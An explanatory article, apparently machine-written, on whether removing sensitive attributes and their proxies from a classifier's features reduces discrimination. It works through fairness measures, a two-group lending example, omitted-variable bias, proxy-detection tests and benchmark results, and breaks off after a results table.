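# Feature selection as a remedy for discrimination in classifiers

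## Classifiers, features and the measurement of group gaps

A classifier is a rule that sorts cases into categories using recorded information about them. Banks use classifiers to decide who gets a loan, employers to shortlist applicants, and courts to estimate which defendants will be arrested again. Most modern classifiers are built by supervised learning, in which a developer gives a program many past cases with known outcomes and the program searches for a rule that reproduces those outcomes as accurately as it can. If the past outcomes differ between men and women, or between racial groups, the rule will usually reproduce the difference in new decisions.

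An obvious remedy for discrimination is to restrict the features a classifier uses, but people who work on the problem disagree about how. Some would remove only race or sex, while others would also remove features that act as proxies for them. Others would choose features by their causal role, or by fairness scores and public judgement, and some would keep every feature and correct the disparity elsewhere. Comparing these positions requires a few terms and formulas.

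### The parts of a classifier

A feature is a piece of information about a person that the classifier takes as input, such as income or postcode. The label Y is the recorded outcome that the developer trains the classifier to predict. For a loan, Y = 1 if the borrower repaid and Y = 0 if not. The classifier usually uses the features to compute a score R, an estimate of the chance that Y = 1, and a threshold turns the score into a decision Ŷ. Accuracy is the share of cases in which Ŷ and Y agree. The textbook chapter *Classification* gives the rule that makes the fewest mistakes, which is to decide Ŷ = 1 whenever the chance of Y = 1, given the features, is above one half. This rule treats all mistakes as equally bad, but lenders do not. In the chapter's credit example, a default costs six times what a good loan earns, so the lender breaks even when the chance of repayment is 6/7, or about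 86%.

The sensitive attribute, S, is a characteristic such as race, sex or age on which discrimination is illegal or at least suspect. A group's base rate is the share of its members whose label is positive. Leaving S out of the classifier's inputs is called unawareness. The standard worry about unawareness is that the remaining inputs may include proxies, which are features or combinations of features that predict S. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, measure the strength of proxies by training a second classifier to predict S from all the other features. They compute its AUC, the probability that it scores a random member of one group above a random member of the other. An AUC of 0.5 means the classifier does no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 means it separates the groups perfectly.

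The data can also have label bias, meaning that the recorded outcomes are systematically wrong in a way that disadvantages one group. Ceccon and colleagues give the example of medical records, where people with poor access to doctors appear healthier than they are because their illnesses go undiagnosed. A classifier can reproduce such labels perfectly and still do harm, and the error also affects any fairness measure that uses Y.

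### What feature selection is ordinarily for

Feature selection is usually done for reasons unrelated to fairness. *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection* (Guyon and Elisseeff, 2003) lists three aims: better predictions, faster and cheaper predictors, and a better understanding of the process that produced the data. One of its typical examples is diagnosing cancer from gene activity, where there are 6,000 to 60,000 variables and often fewer than 100 patients, so reducing the number of inputs is almost necessary.

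Feature selection methods can be sorted into three families. Filters pick features before training and independently of the classifier, for instance by ranking features by their correlation with the label. Wrappers train the classifier on many subsets of features and keep the subset that predicts best. Embedded methods select features during training, as a decision tree does when it chooses which feature to split on.

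Guyon and Elisseeff also showed, with small constructed examples, that a feature's usefulness depends on the other features available. If two features are perfectly correlated, one is redundant, and dropping it loses no information. Yet a feature with no predictive power of its own can improve a classifier considerably when combined with another. Similarly, the usefulness of group membership to a decision-maker depends on what else the decision-maker knows.

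The aims have changed little since. In *SelectArena*, Schäfer, Matus and colleagues (2026) compared 15 selection methods on 71 real tabular datasets for predictive performance, running time, the stability of the selected subset and the ability to reject added noise. They found that a simple statistical filter, the F-test, was the most balanced choice, while methods that search through subsets were slow, unstable and poor at prediction. A method could do well on all four criteria while keeping a strong proxy for race that also predicts the label, so ordinary feature selection, even when done well, offers no particular protection against group gaps.

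### Measures of the gap between groups

The simplest measure compares how often two groups, a and b, receive the favourable decision:

Demographic parity gap = |P(Ŷ = 1 | S = a) − P(Ŷ = 1 | S = b)|

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, raised two objections to making this gap zero. A lender could choose carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, and still pass as long as the percentages matched. And if the groups really do repay at different rates, even a lender with perfect foresight would fail. They proposed comparing only people who have the same label:

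Equal opportunity gap = |P(Ŷ = 1 | S = a, Y = 1) − P(Ŷ = 1 | S = b, Y = 1)|

In lending terms, this is the difference between groups in the chance that someone who would repay gets the loan. The stricter condition of equalized odds covers the people who would default as well:

P(Ŷ = 1 | S = a, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | S = b, Y = y), for both y = 1 and y = 0

For y = 1 the two sides are the groups' true positive rates, and for y = 0 they are the false positive rates. A classifier that is always right satisfies equalized odds, but so does one that approves everybody or nobody, so a gap of zero is not in itself evidence of a good classifier. Both measures also accept the label as given. *Classification* acknowledges that where the label reflects existing injustice, equal error rates achieve nothing, and it may be better not to use a trained classifier at all.

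Calibration within groups is a condition on the score:

P(Y = 1 | R = r, S = s) = r, for every score r and every group s

If calibration holds, a predicted 70% chance of repayment means 70% whichever group the applicant belongs to. Ordinary training tends to produce calibration without special effort. In the chapter's example, a random forest, a standard type of classifier, was trained to predict income from US census data, and its scores were close to calibrated for the three largest racial groups. But calibration generally fails when the classifier can't detect group membership from its inputs, including when someone has deliberately removed that ability.

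When base rates differ, these conditions generally cannot all hold at once. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved this for calibration and a score-based version of equalized odds in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. Their motivating case was the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. Critics showed that it wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants. Defenders replied that its scores were equally well calibrated for both groups. The two findings are compatible, and some conflict of this kind was unavoidable because the groups had different re-arrest rates.

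Demographic parity conflicts with the other measures in the same way. In *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) trained models to remove group information from their internal representations. In one set of runs on census data, the demographic parity gap fell from 0.40 to 0.04, but the violation of equalized odds grew from 0.28 to 0.40, and the AUC for predicting the label fell from 0.89 to 0.79.

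The law uses different categories, disparate treatment and disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of the sensitive attribute. Disparate impact means that a rule disadvantages one group much more than another, even though it doesn't mention the attribute. A common test for disparate impact, included in *Fairness Research For Machine Learning Should Integrate Societal Considerations* (Bian and You, 2025), is whether the disadvantaged group's approval rate is at least 80% of the other group's.

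### A lender with two groups and two postcodes

Suppose a lender has 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B. In group A, 80 live in the north of the city and 20 in the south. In group B, these numbers are reversed. In both groups, 80% of northerners and 40% of southerners repay. The labels are accurate, and the lender approves anyone whose predicted chance of repaying is at least 50%.

In group A, 72 people would repay (64 northerners and 8 southerners), compared with 48 in group B (16 northerners and 32 southerners). The base rates are 72% for group A, 48% for group B and 60% overall. The lender's decisions depend on which features it sees.

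| Features the lender sees | Approved in A | Approved in B | Approval gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group and postcode | 80% | 20% | 60 points | 70% |
| Postcode only | 80% | 20% | 60 points | 70% |
| Group only | 100% | 0% | 100 points | 62% |
| Neither | 100% | 100% | 0 points | 60% |

If a lender that uses both postcode and group membership drops group membership, its decisions don't change for any applicant. Within each postcode the two groups repay at the same rate, so group membership adds no information once the lender knows the postcode. The lender's decisions involve no disparate treatment, but group B's approval rate is a quarter of group A's, far below the 80% yardstick. Postcode is also a fairly strong proxy for group membership, predicting it with an AUC of 0.80.

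Differences in repayment don't fully explain the approval gap. Of the 72 people in group A who would repay, 64 live in the north and get a loan, a true positive rate of 89%. Of the 48 in group B who would repay, only 16 live in the north and get a loan, a rate of 33%. The equal opportunity gap is therefore 56 points. The false positive rates also differ, at 16 of 28 in group A (57%) and 4 of 52 in group B (8%), so people who would default are much more likely to get a loan if they belong to group A. Yet the scores are perfectly calibrated, since in both groups 80% of the people with a predicted 80% chance of repaying do repay.

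Dropping the postcode as well closes the gap completely. The lender can no longer tell applicants apart, so it gives everyone the same 60% chance of repaying and approves them all. The 40 good payers in the south whom it used to refuse now get loans, but so do 60 more people who default, and accuracy falls from 70% to 60%. Whether those good payers benefit depends on the threshold. If the lender had required a 65% chance, dropping the postcode would have led it to refuse all 200 applicants, and the gap would still have been zero.

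Removing a proxy can also give a decision-maker a new reason to want the sensitive attribute. While the lender had the postcode, it had no use for group membership. Without the postcode, knowing the group raises accuracy from 60% to 62%, because group A's 72% and group B's 48% fall on opposite sides of the threshold. A lender that uses group membership therefore approves all of A and none of B. The incentive is not an artefact of the numbers in this example, though the size of the resulting gap is, since group B misses the threshold by only two points.

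One can put a figure on what dropping the postcode did to fairness overall. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, proved that for any score that is calibrated over the population as a whole:

error imbalance + miscalibration = mean squared error × [P(A | repaid) − P(A | defaulted)]

Error imbalance here is the difference between the groups' average scores among people with the same label. Miscalibration is the difference between the groups' repayment rates among people with the same score. Both are weighted sums, with the most weight where there are many people and the groups are well mixed. Mean squared error is the average squared distance between the score and the outcome. Elzayn and Goldin call the right-hand side the total unfairness budget.

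Group A makes up 60% of those who repay the lender (72 of 120) and 35% of those who default (28 of 80), so the bracket is 0.25 whatever features the lender uses. With the postcode, the mean squared error is 0.20 and the budget is 0.05, and all the unfairness is error imbalance. Without postcode or group, everyone gets a score of 60%, which is too low for group A and too high for group B. The unfairness is then all miscalibration, and the budget rises to 0.06 because the mean squared error rises to 0.24.

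The identity doesn't settle whether that is a bad trade, because it treats the two kinds of error as interchangeable. A creditworthy member of group B, whose chance of getting a loan has risen from one in three to certain, has little reason to think the trade is bad, but the lender might, because it now loses money on 60 more loans.

### The benchmark datasets

Researchers have mostly tested their remedies on the same few datasets. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey of 558 articles, found Adult in 118 of them, COMPAS in 81 and German Credit in 35. Folktables is newer than these three. Ceccon and colleagues report the base rates below.

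- Adult holds 48,842 people from a 1994 US census survey, and the task is to predict an income above $50,000, which 31% of the men and 11% of the women had.
- COMPAS covers defendants in Broward County, Florida, whom the risk tool scored in 2013 and 2014; 61% of the white and 48% of the Black defendants have the favourable label, no recorded reoffence.
- German Credit describes people who borrowed from a bank in southern Germany between 1973 and 1975, with a good repayment record for 73% of those over 25 and 58% of the younger ones.
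- Folktables is a software package for drawing prediction tasks from recent US census surveys, among them an employment task in which 57% of white people and 50% of others have a job.

All three older datasets have faults that affect how far results from them can be trusted. The COMPAS label records re-arrest, which depends on where the police patrol as well as on who commits crimes, so label bias is likely. German Credit includes only people who were creditworthy enough to get a loan. Worse, it does not reveal their sex, because one code covers both single men and women who are married, separated or divorced. Many fairness papers extracted a sex variable from it anyway, and *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* describes such experiments as noisy at best.

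The Adult dataset's weakness is its $50,000 income threshold. *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021), which introduced Folktables, points out that $50,000 was the 76th percentile of income in 1994, but the 88th among Black people and the 89th among women. Because nearly every woman in the data has a negative label, a standard model is right about women 93% of the time, against 85% overall, although models usually do worse on disadvantaged groups. When Ding and colleagues rebuilt the dataset with exact incomes and moved the threshold, achieving demographic parity reduced accuracy much more near $25,000 than near $50,000. Experiments on Adult may well understate how much accuracy would be lost by closing the gap elsewhere. On the Folktables income task, the same fairness intervention also had very different effects from one US state to the next.

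## The case for leaving out the sensitive attribute

Unawareness is the simplest of the proposed remedies, since the developer drops race or sex and changes nothing else. Computer scientists tend to mention it only to dismiss it, and Wu, Blume and Yeung (2025), in *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice*, call it "naive". It has a better reputation outside computer science. The philosopher Hinsch (2026), in *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, argues that the approach rests on an inadequate idea of discrimination but has played a significant part in the fight against unfair treatment since the 1960s. Schufa, Germany's largest credit bureau, leaves gender out of its scores.

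### What the rule guarantees

Write f(x, s) for the decision a classifier makes about a person with features x and sensitive attribute s. Under unawareness,

f(x, a) = f(x, b) for every x

A classifier that leaves out the sensitive attribute makes the same decision for two people whose other features match, whichever groups they belong to. For example, if it leaves out race, changing only the entry for race on an application would not change the outcome.

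An example from Hinsch shows the moral appeal of leaving out the sensitive attribute. An employer hesitates to promote a well-qualified woman because women, on average, leave leadership positions earlier than men. She has never thought of leaving, and she protests, "Don't judge me by my group!" The employer's statistics may be perfectly accurate, so better data would not answer her complaint. Unawareness does, because the employer can no longer count her sex against her. It also stops a lender who lacks the postcode from approving everyone in group A and nobody in group B, as happened in the earlier example.

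Unawareness is also easy to check. An auditor needs only the list of inputs and can do the check before the classifier has made any decisions. Checking an equal opportunity gap requires outcomes for many people in each group, labels that the auditor trusts, and a decision to prefer that measure to the ones that conflict with it.

In *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity*, Höltgen and Oliver (2025) found that leaving out the sensitive attribute, known as unawareness, can reduce discrimination without necessarily reducing accuracy. The usual objection is that discarding information makes predictions worse for everybody. But when many different models predict about equally well, which is called model multiplicity, it's quite plausible that some of them don't need the sensitive attribute.

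Still, the guarantee covers only people whose features match exactly, and with fifty features hardly any two applicants do. It doesn't limit the use of proxies, which is why *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024) calls the rule too permissive. It also doesn't limit the gap between groups.

Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, proposes a stricter standard, under which a model's internal logic may not depend on group membership even indirectly. The test is to train a second classifier to guess the sensitive attribute from how much each feature contributed to each decision. If the second classifier guesses better than chance, the model treats the groups differently. The lender who uses only the postcode would fail this test, although it treats all northerners alike. Whether the fault lies with the lender or the test depends on how one defines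 equal treatment, and defenders of unawareness can reasonably say that they never promised the stricter kind.

Unawareness also doesn't require anyone to stop recording the attribute. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics*, distinguish deliberate omission from cases where the information is missing or inaccessible. The difference matters because a bank that records its customers' race but withholds it from the classifier can still measure the gap between groups, while a bank that never collected it can only estimate the gap.

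### What removal does in a linear model

How much of a gap does removal take away? In a linear model there is an exact answer. Suppose that

Y = βX + γS + noise

Here Y is a numerical outcome such as a salary, X is a feature, and S is 1 for members of the advantaged group and 0 for everyone else. The coefficient γ is the average difference in outcome between the groups among people with the same X. Let ΔX be the difference between the groups' average values of X. A model that uses both X and S recovers the equation, and the gap between the groups' mean predictions is

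gap with S = βΔX + γ

Now the developer drops S and fits the best straight line using X alone. Because X varies with S, it absorbs part of the effect of S, and its coefficient moves from β to

b = β + γ × Cov(X, S) / Var(X)

Statisticians call this omitted variable bias. The new gap is bΔX. Since S takes only the values 0 and 1, ΔX equals Cov(X, S) / Var(S), and substituting this into the second term gives

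gap without S = βΔX + γ × Cov(X, S)² / (Var(X) × Var(S)) = βΔX + γR²

R² is the share of the variation in S that X explains. The same formula holds with many features, except that βΔX becomes a sum over the features and R² comes from a regression of S on all of them. Leaving out S therefore removes γ(1 − R²) and leaves the rest. The amount removed falls from all of γ when R² is 0 to none of it when R² is 1. R² and AUC measure proxy strength on different scales, so the postcode in the lender example has an AUC of 0.80 but an R² of 0.36.

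Take βΔX = 10 and R² = 0.5, and let γ vary.

| γ | Gap with S | Gap without S |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 16 | 13 |
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| −6 | 4 | 7 |

A γ of 6 could describe a firm that has paid men more than women with the same experience. Before removal, the predictions for a man and a woman with equal experience are 6 points apart. After removal, they are identical, as intended. But the gap between the groups falls only from 16 to 13. Because men have more experience on average, the regression now attributes part of the men's premium to experience, making that coefficient 30% larger than it should be.

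When γ is 0, group membership adds no information beyond X, so removing it changes no prediction. This was the case for the lender who dropped group membership but kept the postcode. The whole gap of 10 comes from the groups' difference in X. Whether that is acceptable depends on what X is and how the groups came to differ in it, which unawareness does not take into account.

A γ of −6 means that the disadvantaged group does better than its features suggest. This fits an argument by the legal scholar Sandra Mayson that if police arrest Black men for minor violations and let white men go, three prior arrests are weaker evidence of danger in a Black defendant than in a white one. A model that uses race can allow for the difference. A blind model has to treat the two records alike, which widens the gap from 4 to 7.

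Narrowing the gap between groups can also harm the group it is meant to help. Risk tools that ignore gender overestimate the chance that women will reoffend. Women get more favorable predictions when gender is included, so dropping it narrows the gap at their expense. Hinsch points out a similar effect in car insurance, where women cause fewer accidents on average but pay the same as men under gender-blind pricing.

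Without data on S, nobody can tell which row of the table applies. Even with the data, a developer's estimate of γ includes any label bias, so a positive estimate may reflect a real difference in repayment or performance, or just a record of unfair treatment. The regression cannot separate the two.

Removing the sensitive attribute often reduces accuracy only slightly. It raises the mean squared error by γ² × Var(S) × (1 − R²), which for two groups of equal size is 4.5 when γ is 6 or −6. If the noise has a standard deviation of 20, the error rises from 400 to 404.5, or about 1%. This fits Höltgen and Oliver's claim that unawareness need not reduce accuracy, though it also suggests that accuracy is a poor guide to whether removal has helped or hurt a group.

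A developer can also satisfy the rule without distorting b by training the model with S and then entering the same value of S for everyone when making decisions. The decision depends only on X, as unawareness requires, but the coefficient stays at β and the gap is 10 in all three rows. Žliobaitė (2017), in *Fairness-aware machine learning*, similarly argued that training needs the sensitive attribute to work out how much of the inequality is justifiable, but that the final model should not use it. Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, likewise proposed a method for eliminating proxy effects that preserves more accuracy than banning the contentious variables. Using the same value of S for everyone narrows the gap from 13 to 10 for the firm that underpaid women, but it is the worst option for the defendants in Mayson's argument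 because it entirely removes the correction in their favour.

The formula describes average predictions, and decisions made with a threshold need not follow it. Suppose γ is still 6, the groups are equally large, and X follows a bell curve of the same width in each. If the threshold is the overall average, removing the sensitive attribute cuts the difference in approval rates from 89 to 68 points, much as one would expect. If the threshold is 18 points above the average, as a very selective employer might set it, removal raises the share of the advantaged group that passes from 2.3% to 3.8%, while almost nobody in the other group passes in either case. The gap in approval rates therefore grows even though the gap in mean predictions shrinks. This happens because removal increases the coefficient on X, which spreads the scores out, and almost everyone with a very high score belongs to the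 advantaged group.

### Redlining and the turn to awareness

Doubts about unawareness are nearly as old as research on discrimination by classifiers. In *Discrimination-aware data mining*, Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini (2008) studied classification rules, which are if-then patterns extracted from past decisions. They showed that deleting every discriminatory attribute is not enough when other background knowledge is available, and they proved a formal link between discriminatory rules and apparently safe ones. In *Data Mining for Discrimination Discovery*, the same researchers gave the standard example of redlining, in which lenders often refuse credit to people from a certain neighbourhood. Even if the lending data does not record race, census data can show that most people who live there belong to one ethnic minority.

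Calders and Verwer called the discrimination that remains after the sensitive attribute is removed the "red-lining effect". *Three naive Bayes approaches for discrimination-free classification* (2010) starts from labels produced by biased decisions and modifies naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier, to make its decisions statistically independent of the sensitive attribute. This is a much stricter requirement than unawareness. For the firm with the gap of 16, independence means closing the whole gap, including the 10 points that come from differences in experience. That goes too far if the biased decisions were confined to pay, but it may not if the firm also kept women from gaining experience.

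The effect also occurs in large datasets. *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"* tested a version of a Facebook advertising tool that doesn't use demographic features. The tool finds new people who resemble an existing audience. Given audiences skewed by gender, age, race or political leaning, it returned audiences with the same skews.

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, turned the slogan around. They kept the principle that similar people should get similar treatment, but wanted someone to state what similarity means for the task. Their framework needs a metric d(x, y), which measures how different two people are for the purpose at hand, and a classifier M that assigns each person a probability of each outcome. The classifier is fair if, for every pair,

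D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

where D is the distance between the two sets of probabilities. If two applicants differ by 0.1, for example, their chances of getting the loan may differ by at most 10 percentage points. Subject to that condition, the decision-maker can pursue whatever goals it likes.

Unawareness is a special case of this condition in which the metric puts people with identical features at distance 0 and all other pairs at distance 1, where the condition imposes no constraint. On this view, the weakness of unawareness is its very crude measure of similarity.

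Judging similarity may require the sensitive attribute, as an example from Dwork and colleagues, retold by Wu and colleagues, shows. Suppose the most talented people in a minority group go into science and engineering and the less talented go into finance, while the reverse is true in the general population. An organisation that looks for talent but ignores group membership will favour people in finance, and so will pick the less talented members of the minority. The linear model above cannot represent this problem because it assumes that a feature means the same thing in every group. A quota would not help much either, since the organisation might fill it with the same less talented candidates.

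Awareness requires a metric. Dwork and colleagues call finding it one of the most challenging aspects of their framework, and suggest that a regulator might impose one or a civil rights organisation might propose one. Unawareness needs no metric, which is probably part of why it has lasted. Another probable reason is the widespread assumption among American legal scholars, described in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024), that leaving out protected characteristics is normally enough to avoid disparate treatment.

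### Do people want blindness for its own sake?

If using race or sex is wrong in itself, it shouldn't matter that a tool blind to them sometimes does more harm to the disadvantaged group. *Breaking Taboos in Fair Machine Learning* (Nyarko, Goel and Sommers, 2021) tested whether people see it that way. In July 2020 the study recruited a representative sample of 1,009 American adults and asked them about tools that estimate how dangerous it would be to release a defendant before trial. Half considered whether the tool should take race into account, and half considered gender. They chose between a blind tool and one that used the attribute, and the study converted their answers to a scale from −3 (strongly prefer the blind tool) to 3 (strongly prefer the one that used the attribute).

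Among the 126 people who got no further information, 90% of those asked about race preferred the blind tool and 76% strongly preferred it. For gender the figure was 65%. Another 120 people first read a short passage about some experts' view that a blind tool could lead to worse outcomes for Black or female defendants. The passage on race used Mayson's argument about arrests. In this group the average preference was close to zero, with no detectable leaning towards the blind tool. The shift was clear for race (p < 0.001) and borderline for gender (p = 0.048). Separate samples of 209 computer scientists and 249 practising lawyers, asked the same questions, shifted by similar amounts.

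Another 613 participants saw how many defendants each tool would release. The blind tool always released 50 of every 100 defendants in each group, while the alternative released 30, 45, 50, 55 or 70 of every 100 Black or female defendants. Support for the alternative rose with the number released. People who learned that using race would mean releasing fewer Black defendants gave almost the same answers as people who were told nothing about the effects. Nyarko and colleagues infer that most people already assume that using race will hurt Black defendants, and that many object to it for that reason.

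I̶t is a good inference but not the only one available.

Participants who accepted the race-specific tool after reading the passage mostly said they did so because it would predict better, and only two gave a clear sign that higher release rates for Black defendants had swayed them. The numbers alone also persuaded people less than the story about arrests did. Perhaps respondents were reluctant to admit that they cared about outcomes. Or perhaps the story convinced them that two people with three arrests each are not really alike. If so, they still believed in treating like cases alike but had changed their minds about which cases are alike.

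There are also reasons to be cautious about the size of the shift. Participants read only one side of the argument, and none received information about public safety. About 120 people were split between race and gender, so each average is based on roughly 60 answers. On average, people moved to indifference, not support. When participants in the group without extra information had to choose between two reasons for blindness, only a quarter chose the reason about outcomes over the wrongness of categorising people. An earlier survey by Galen Harrison and colleagues, which Nyarko and colleagues cite, found a general preference for blind algorithms even when they led to unequal outcomes.

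Nyarko and colleagues propose that policymakers fit the model both with and without the protected attribute, and include the attribute only if doing so benefits members of the protected group. In the linear model, this means checking the sign of γ before deciding whether to leave the attribute out.

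## The case for removing proxies as well

A classifier can often predict a sensitive attribute from the other features, so many people conclude that the developer should remove these proxies as well. Feature selection is a popular way to do this, and Ceccon and colleagues expect that policymakers may want practitioners to find and remove strong proxies.

The conclusion also assumes that the classifier uses what it could infer from the proxies. It doesn't settle which features to remove, because some proxies are much easier to remove than others, and some are useful for prediction.

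### Strong, weak and useful proxies

A single column can reveal a person's sex. The Adult dataset has a "relationship" column whose values include husband and wife, and Pelegrina, Couceiro and Duarte (2023), in *A Statistical Approach to Detect Sensitive Features in a Group Fairness Setting*, point out that "husband" identifies a person as a man. In a browsing history, no single website reveals much about a person's sex, but the whole list may reveal it quite reliably.

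Weak proxies add up quickly. Suppose a dataset has many independent features, each following a bell curve of the same width in two equally large groups, with the group averages a fifth of a standard deviation apart. Each feature has a correlation of only 0.10 with S and predicts it with an AUC of 0.56. Together, 25 of them reach an AUC of 0.76, and 100 reach 0.92. Dropping one of the hundred makes almost no difference. To bring the AUC down to 0.60, a developer would have to drop 97.

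It also matters whether a proxy predicts the label for reasons unrelated to S. A first name reveals sex, but among women (or among men) it probably does very little to predict who will repay a loan. The name is useful to a classifier only if sex helps to predict the recorded label once the other features are known. Anyone with a good reason to hide sex from the classifier therefore has the same reason to hide the name, and loses little other useful information by doing so.

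The postcode in the earlier lender example is a harder case. It predicts repayment within each group, so it would be useful even if everyone belonged to one group. Whether a lender should keep such a feature depends partly on why southerners repay less often.

A single column can be both kinds of proxy. In the Adult dataset, 45% of married people earn more than $50,000, against 7% of everyone else, so "husband" helps predict income by indicating marriage, but it also indicates sex. Recoding "husband" and "wife" as "spouse" would keep most of the information about marriage and discard much of the information about sex, which makes it a more precise remedy than dropping the column.

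### Detecting proxies

The simplest check is to compare each feature with S, usually by correlation, but correlation picks up only linear relationships. In an example adapted from *Beyond Demographic Parity* (Mougan, State and colleagues, 2023), a feature takes the values −2, −1, 1 and 2 equally often. Everyone at −1 or 1 belongs to group A, and everyone at −2 or 2 belongs to group B. The feature has zero correlation with group membership, even though a person's group can be determined exactly from it.

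Dependence tests can find relationships of this kind. One of them, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, starts by measuring how similar each pair of people is on the feature and, separately, how similar they are on S. If K and L are the two tables of similarities for n people, and H is a matrix that subtracts the averages, then

HSIC = trace(KHLH) / (n − 1)²

A high value means that people who resemble each other on the feature tend to belong to the same group. Pelegrina and colleagues used a normalised version of this test, but compared features with the label Y rather than S. In four datasets, the features that depended most on the label also defined the groups with the largest gaps in a classifier's error rates. On Adult, marital status and relationship scored higher than sex, and race scored very low. Running the test against both S and Y would help a developer roughly separate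 the features that only reveal S from those that also predict the label.

Any test that examines one feature at a time will miss weak proxies that work together, such as the hundred features above. Proxy strength does reflect them because it uses all the remaining features together, but it depends on the classifier that predicts S. In the example with values from −2 to 2, a logistic regression would have an AUC of 0.5 because it can only add up weighted features, while a decision tree would reach 1. A low proxy strength therefore shows only that one classifier predicted S poorly, and a better one might predict it more accurately.

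#### The balanced-error test

How predictable does S have to be before it matters? Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, answered this for the 80% rule. They imagine an employer, Alice, who doesn't use S and keeps her algorithm secret. Bob has to certify that she isn't liable for disparate impact, and he can see only her data. Bob tries to predict S from the other features and measures his success by the balanced error rate, the average of his error rates in the two groups:

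BER = ½ × [P(predicts b | S = a) + P(predicts a | S = b)]

Tossing a coin gives 0.5. So does predicting the larger group every time, which is why ordinary accuracy would be misleading here.

Let β be the share of the disadvantaged group that Alice selects. If she breaks the 80% rule, she selects at least β/0.8, or 1.25β, of the other group. Her decisions can then serve as a crude predictor of S: assign everyone she selects to the advantaged group and everyone she rejects to the disadvantaged one. This predictor is wrong about β of the disadvantaged group and at most 1 − 1.25β of the advantaged group, so

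BER ≤ ½ × (β + 1 − 1.25β) = ½ − β/8

If nobody can use the features to predict group membership, S, with a balanced error as low as a threshold that depends on β, then no algorithm that uses those features and selects a share β of the disadvantaged group can break the 80% rule. For the lender who used the postcode, β was 0.20, which gives a threshold of 0.475. Predicting group membership from the postcode gives a balanced error of 0.20, which is below the threshold, so Bob would refuse to certify the data.

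The test becomes very strict for selective decisions. An employer who hires 5% of the disadvantaged group needs features with a balanced error above 0.494, and few samples are large enough to distinguish that from chance. Feldman and colleagues also noticed that an employer could exploit this by interviewing many applicants from the protected group without hiring them, which lowers β and makes discrimination harder to detect. *The cost of fairness in classification* (2017) proves that in the extreme case, a balanced error of exactly one half gives no guarantee unless one also knows the selection rates.

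Failing the test shows only that some algorithm using Alice's data could discriminate, not that Alice does. As an alternative to dropping columns, Feldman and colleagues propose adjusting the values of each feature until its distribution is similar in both groups.

#### Testing what the classifier uses

Anyone with access to a trained classifier can use the Equal Treatment Inspector, the test behind the stricter standard that Ferrara proposes, to check whether the classifier uses its proxies. Mougan and colleagues divide the data into three parts and train the classifier on the first. They then split each of its predictions on the second part into Shapley values, the amounts that each feature contributes. In a linear model with independent features, a feature's contribution is its coefficient multiplied by the difference between the person's value and the average. They train the inspector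 to predict S from these contributions, then use the third part to test statistically whether its AUC is above 0.5.

They tested this on 10,000 artificial cases, increasing the correlation between one feature and S. When the label depended on that feature, the inspector's AUC rose with the correlation. When it didn't, the classifier ignored the feature and the inspector's AUC stayed near 0.5, but tests on the raw features falsely indicated discrimination. A strong proxy can therefore be harmless, at least until someone retrains the classifier on labels that the proxy helps predict.

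The inspector can also detect differences that cancel out. If one feature raises women's scores and another lowers them by the same amount, the demographic parity gap may be zero even though the contributions differ. Mougan and colleagues proved that independence of the contributions guarantees demographic parity, while the reverse does not hold, so their standard is stricter.

A developer can examine the inspector itself to find out which features reveal S, as *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) also recommends. On the Folktables income task, education was a strong proxy for race, and hours worked mattered less. But education is also among the more defensible reasons for predicting a high income, so the technical finding that it is a proxy is not enough to decide whether to remove it.

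### Removing proxies one at a time

Ceccon and colleagues describe a simple procedure for removal:

1. Train a classifier to predict S from the remaining features, and record its AUC.
2. Drop the feature that is most correlated with S.
3. Repeat until the classifier predicts S no better than chance.

The procedure chooses features to remove one by one, but stops based on how strongly they jointly predict S. It is quick when one or two columns carry most of the information about S, but very destructive when many columns each carry a little. It also doesn't use the label, so it may drop a useful feature like the postcode before a nearly useless one like the first name.

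Ceccon and colleagues used the procedure to study how proxies interact with label bias. They tested eight pairs of a dataset and a sensitive attribute, excluding the attribute from the inputs. Besides the familiar benchmarks, the datasets included Communities and Crime, which records crime rates in American communities, and two sets of medical images: the NIH chest X-rays and Fitzpatrick17k, a collection of photographs of skin conditions. To create label bias, they changed 20%, 80% or all of the disadvantaged group's positive labels to negative. They did this only in the data used to build the classifiers, so they could measure the equal opportunity gap against the original labels in the test data. They repeated each experiment ten times.

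The table gives their results for logistic regression on the tabular data and neural networks on the images, ordered by proxy strength.

| Dataset and attribute | Proxy strength (AUC) | Gap, no labels flipped | Gap, 20% flipped | Gap, all flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH chest X-rays, gender | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| Adult, marital status | 0.99 | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| Communities and Crime, race | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
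| Adult, gender | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| Fitzpatrick17k, skin type | 0.89 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| German Credit, age | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| COMPAS, race | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Folktables, race | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

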